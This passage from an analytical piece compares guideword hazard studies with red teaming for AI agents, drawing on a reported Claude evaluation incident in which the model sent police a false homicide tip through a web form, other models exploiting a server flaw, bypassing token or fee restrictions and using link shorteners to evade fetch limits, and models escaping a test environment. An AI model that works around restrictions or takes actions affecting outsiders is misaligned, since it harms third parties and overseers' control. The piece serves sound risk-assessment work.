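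According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so it arguably broke none of the rules.

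A team would first have had to replace that list with an intent, such as "Complete an example task without affecting anyone outside the test." The guideword AS WELL AS, applied to the task's effects, would then mean that the model finishes the task and also sends a message to a stranger. A non-specialist may be better placed than an engineer to consider this possibility, since anyone who has managed a public inbox knows that somebody has to read the messages.

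The team would probably have imagined nuisance messages to shops and given the row a low severity. They would have been much less likely to think of a murder inquiry, but they wouldn't have needed to, because capturing each form before it leaves the browser, or using saved copies of the pages, deals with both. However, a team that pictured only nuisance messages might have accepted the objection that saved pages are less realistic, so this case gives guidewords only moderate support.

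Red teamers could have run the model on several hundred pages with form submissions blocked, then counted the messages it invented. They would have had to decide beforehand that a polite, harmless-looking form counted as a failure. An automatic grader that checked only for the forbidden actions would have passed this run.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Applying the guideword LATE to detection would have led the team to ask who was reading the records of these tests, and how soon.

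The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on what they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

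The exercises with no reachable target involved the same pattern, so NO seems an especially useful guideword for agents. A team can apply NO to every tool, permission and piece of information an agent needs, and consider what the agent will do when that item is missing. At the refund shop, for example, the order lookup might fail while a customer is waiting. The agent should pass the case to staff, but it might instead take the price from the customer's message. The team can write this row without knowing anything about language models.

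### An airline's bereavement fares

The third case reached a tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused.

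In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

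The guidewords fit this case closely. If the intent is "State when a customer must apply for the reduced fare, as the policy page does", applying AFTER produces the error that occurred. Somebody who handled these claims would have recognised the danger at once, because grieving people often book first and do the paperwork later. The team might still have counted the link as a safeguard and closed the row, since each mistake would cost only a few hundred dollars. Having a lawyer on the team would have made that less likely.

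A red team could have found the error with a few ordinary questions about bereavement fares. Testers looking for offensive replies or ways around the chatbot's restrictions would have had no reason to ask about those fares, and a tester who didn't know the policy would have accepted the confident answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so outsiders don't know whether it used a language model or whether it would have given the same answer every time.

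In each of these cases, a plausible question leads to the failure, and a test requiring little effort would have confirmed it. But the cases include only incidents that became public and that somebody could explain afterwards, and they don't show how many useless rows a team would also have written.

### A combined procedure

The cases suggest that guideword studies help red teamers most by supplying scenarios, and that red teaming helps a guideword team most by testing its beliefs about the model and its safeguards. A company could combine the two methods in seven steps.

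| Step | Who does it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guideword study | The mixed team, led by the facilitator | A worksheet that includes the dismissed questions |
| 2. Ranking | The same team, with a manager who would answer for the harm | The severity of each row, and whether its likelihood is measured or guessed |
| 3. Test plan | The engineer and the leader of the red team | A test and a pass mark for each row, or the reason for not testing it |
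| 4. Red teaming | People who did not build the agent | Every prompt, reply and action, and the number of attempts |
| 5. Return of surprises | The facilitator, the engineer and someone who knows the work | New rows, with the question that would have led to each |
| 6. Launch decision | A senior manager who did not build the agent | A signed list of unresolved rows and limits on use |
| 7. Repetition | A named owner | A log of what changed and which rows the team reopened |

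Reid and colleagues take a distinction from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. Identifying a risk means working out what could happen, analysing it means measuring what one can about its likelihood and impact, and evaluating it means deciding whether it is acceptable. A guideword study mainly identifies risks, while red teaming mainly analyses them but also identifies some. The manager at step 6 still has to decide how many wrong refunds the shop should tolerate, because neither method can determine that.

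The shop cannot test everything, so the team should rank the rows before testing. Many risk assessments multiply severity by likelihood, but a guess about how often a model will accept a forged note is very unreliable. The team should therefore send severe rows with unknown likelihood to the testers first. At the refund shop, these would include the electric shock and the forged notes. The rows about delivery charges and proof of posting need only a corrected policy.

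The test plan turns the chosen rows into trials with a pass mark, as the shop did for double refunds and forged notes. Some rows need a test of a safeguard instead. For example, if the worksheet lists the test agent as unable to reach the real payment system, the engineer should try to reach it.

If the red team spent all its time on the worksheet, it would find little that the guideword team hadn't imagined. The shop might reserve a third of the 40 available hours, or about 13, for testers who haven't seen the worksheet, though no experiment supports that fraction. Comparing these testers' findings with the worksheet would also give a rough idea of how much the guideword team missed.

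The fifth step is easy to skip, because engineers want to fix a problem and move on. Suppose the testers discover that when the order lookup fails, the agent does take the price from the customer's message. An engineer can fix that in an afternoon. But if the team also records the finding in the worksheet, they can look for what else the agent might accept on the customer's word, such as the date of posting or the condition of the lamp, and the testers can try those too.

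The manager at step 6 can also choose to launch in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. In the first stage, the refund agent could prepare refunds for staff to approve. If staff checked 300 of these carefully and found no wrong ones, the shop could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of wrong refunds was below about 1 per cent for similar customers. It could then let the agent pay refunds of up to £20 without approval, and later up to £100. Dishonest customers may not appear until the agent pays without approval, so the early stages are a better test for ordinary mistakes than for attacks.

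Changes to the model, the policy or the tools should reopen the rows that depend on them, and so should incidents at other companies. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and by the following day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a batch of records that contained a fourth incident. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million records, found no others of similar severity. A company can review past tests in this way only if it has kept the records.

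Whether the guideword study or the red teaming comes first matters less than whether the results of each inform the other. A developer with an early prototype might reasonably spend an afternoon testing it before the first guideword meeting, as long as the team records the results and doesn't limit its analysis to them.

### What the rules ask for

Rules and standards generally call for companies to identify risks but don't specify how. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the most detailed for frontier models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to list possible large-scale risks, drawing on information about the model, similar models and past incidents, and then decide which ones their model poses. They must always consider loss of control, cyberattacks,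 harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also write scenarios for each risk they identify.

A developer could use guidewords to write those scenarios, but the code does not require it. The code is more specific about testing and lists red teaming as an example of a suitable evaluation. The AI Act itself goes further and requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, again by any method they choose. A refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

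IEC 31010 (2019), the international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes HAZOP, along with SWIFT, FMEA and several dozen others. It is a guide to choosing among them, so a company that used only brainstorming and a checklist could still say it had followed the standard.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations describe the context in which they will use a system and its likely effects on people, a step that resembles the preparation for a HAZOP. Its companion document on generative AI (2024) lists 12 risks and suggests red teaming as one way to discover unforeseen failures.

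None of these documents requires a guideword study, and only a few developers are legally required to carry out adversarial testing. Requiring HAZOP by name would be premature because nobody has shown that it works better for AI than other structured methods, and companies might respond by filling in worksheets by rote. A regulator could more reasonably ask for a record of which questions a company considered, which it dismissed and why. Either HAZOP or STPA would produce that record.

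### A trial that would settle the matter

A trial comparing guideword studies with red teaming would need at least four groups, because the two differ in both their method and the information they use.

| Group | What the teams receive | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | A written description of the deployment | Discuss freely what could go wrong |
| Guidewords | The same description | Carry out a HAZOP |
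| Red teaming | The description and the running system | Test it however they like |
| Combined | The description and the running system | Spend half their hours on a HAZOP and half on testing |

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the guidewords, which none of the studies of HAZOP for AI has done. Comparing the last two would show whether a company that already does red teaming should spend some of those hours on a guideword study instead. The most obvious comparison, guidewords against red teaming, would be the hardest to interpret because only the red team would have seen the system run.

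Each team would have 40 person-hours, for example five people for eight hours. This would include preparation, such as dividing the system into nodes or setting up automated attacks. The organisers would also have to set a computing budget and decide whether teams could use language models, since otherwise a red team could buy thousands of extra attempts. They should match people for experience, then assign them to groups at random. Each team in the guideword and combined groups would need a trained facilitator, and the brainstorming teams should have equally experienced leaders, because differences in leadership would otherwise distort the comparison.

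Eight teams per group would probably be the minimum. The scores of Mukharror and colleagues' eight HAZOP teams suggest a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If teams in this trial varied as little, eight per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points between two groups. If they varied twice as much, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. At 40 person-hours per team, four groups of eight teams would need 1,280 person-hours.

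A merged list of every team's findings would leave out whatever they all missed, so the organisers should also plant perhaps 20 faults in the deployment beforehand. These would be spread across the shop's policy, the payment software, the agent's instructions and the arrangements for staff. The planted faults give a known total, although they will reflect what whoever chooses them can imagine. An outside group should choose them so that nobody can tailor them to one method.

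An editor would then rewrite every finding in the same plain form, without guidewords or transcripts, so that the people scoring its severity couldn't tell which method had produced it. At least three people should do the scoring, because they will disagree. When three experts checked LITMUS's output, pairs of them agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, on questions simpler than judging how bad a harm would be. The organisers should report whether the ranking of the methods changes when they use only the strictest scorer's scores or only the most lenient scorer's.

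Scorers should also count false findings, by testing each predicted failure where they safely can. The organisers should decide how to group findings before they see any, or a red team could report 50 wordings of the same trick as separate findings. They should also choose the main measure in advance. The share of severe problems found would be sensible, with the total number of findings as a secondary measure.

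The last part of the trial would begin after launch. The company would fix the serious problems that the teams had found, so counting only incidents would give the most successful method little credit. The organisers should therefore also credit a team for predicting a near miss, such as an excessive refund that the £100 limit blocked. After a year, they would check each incident and near miss against all 32 teams' original lists.

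A trial on one refund agent would not show how the two methods compare for every kind of AI. Repeating it with an office assistant and a coding agent would bring the total to 3,840 person-hours, or about two years' work for one person, excluding the organisers' time. An independent body should run the trials, since the consultancies that lead HAZOPs and the companies that sell red teaming both have an interest in the result.

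The organisers could also study non-specialists by drawing half the teams in each group mainly from staff who do the work and giving them the same facilitators as the other teams. They would need about twice as many teams to measure the difference between staff and specialist teams reliably. If the brainstorming teams found as many severe problems as the guideword teams, a company like the shop could drop the grid and give the right people enough time to talk. If the guidewords helped the returns clerks more than they helped the engineers, that would be the strongest reason yet to use them.
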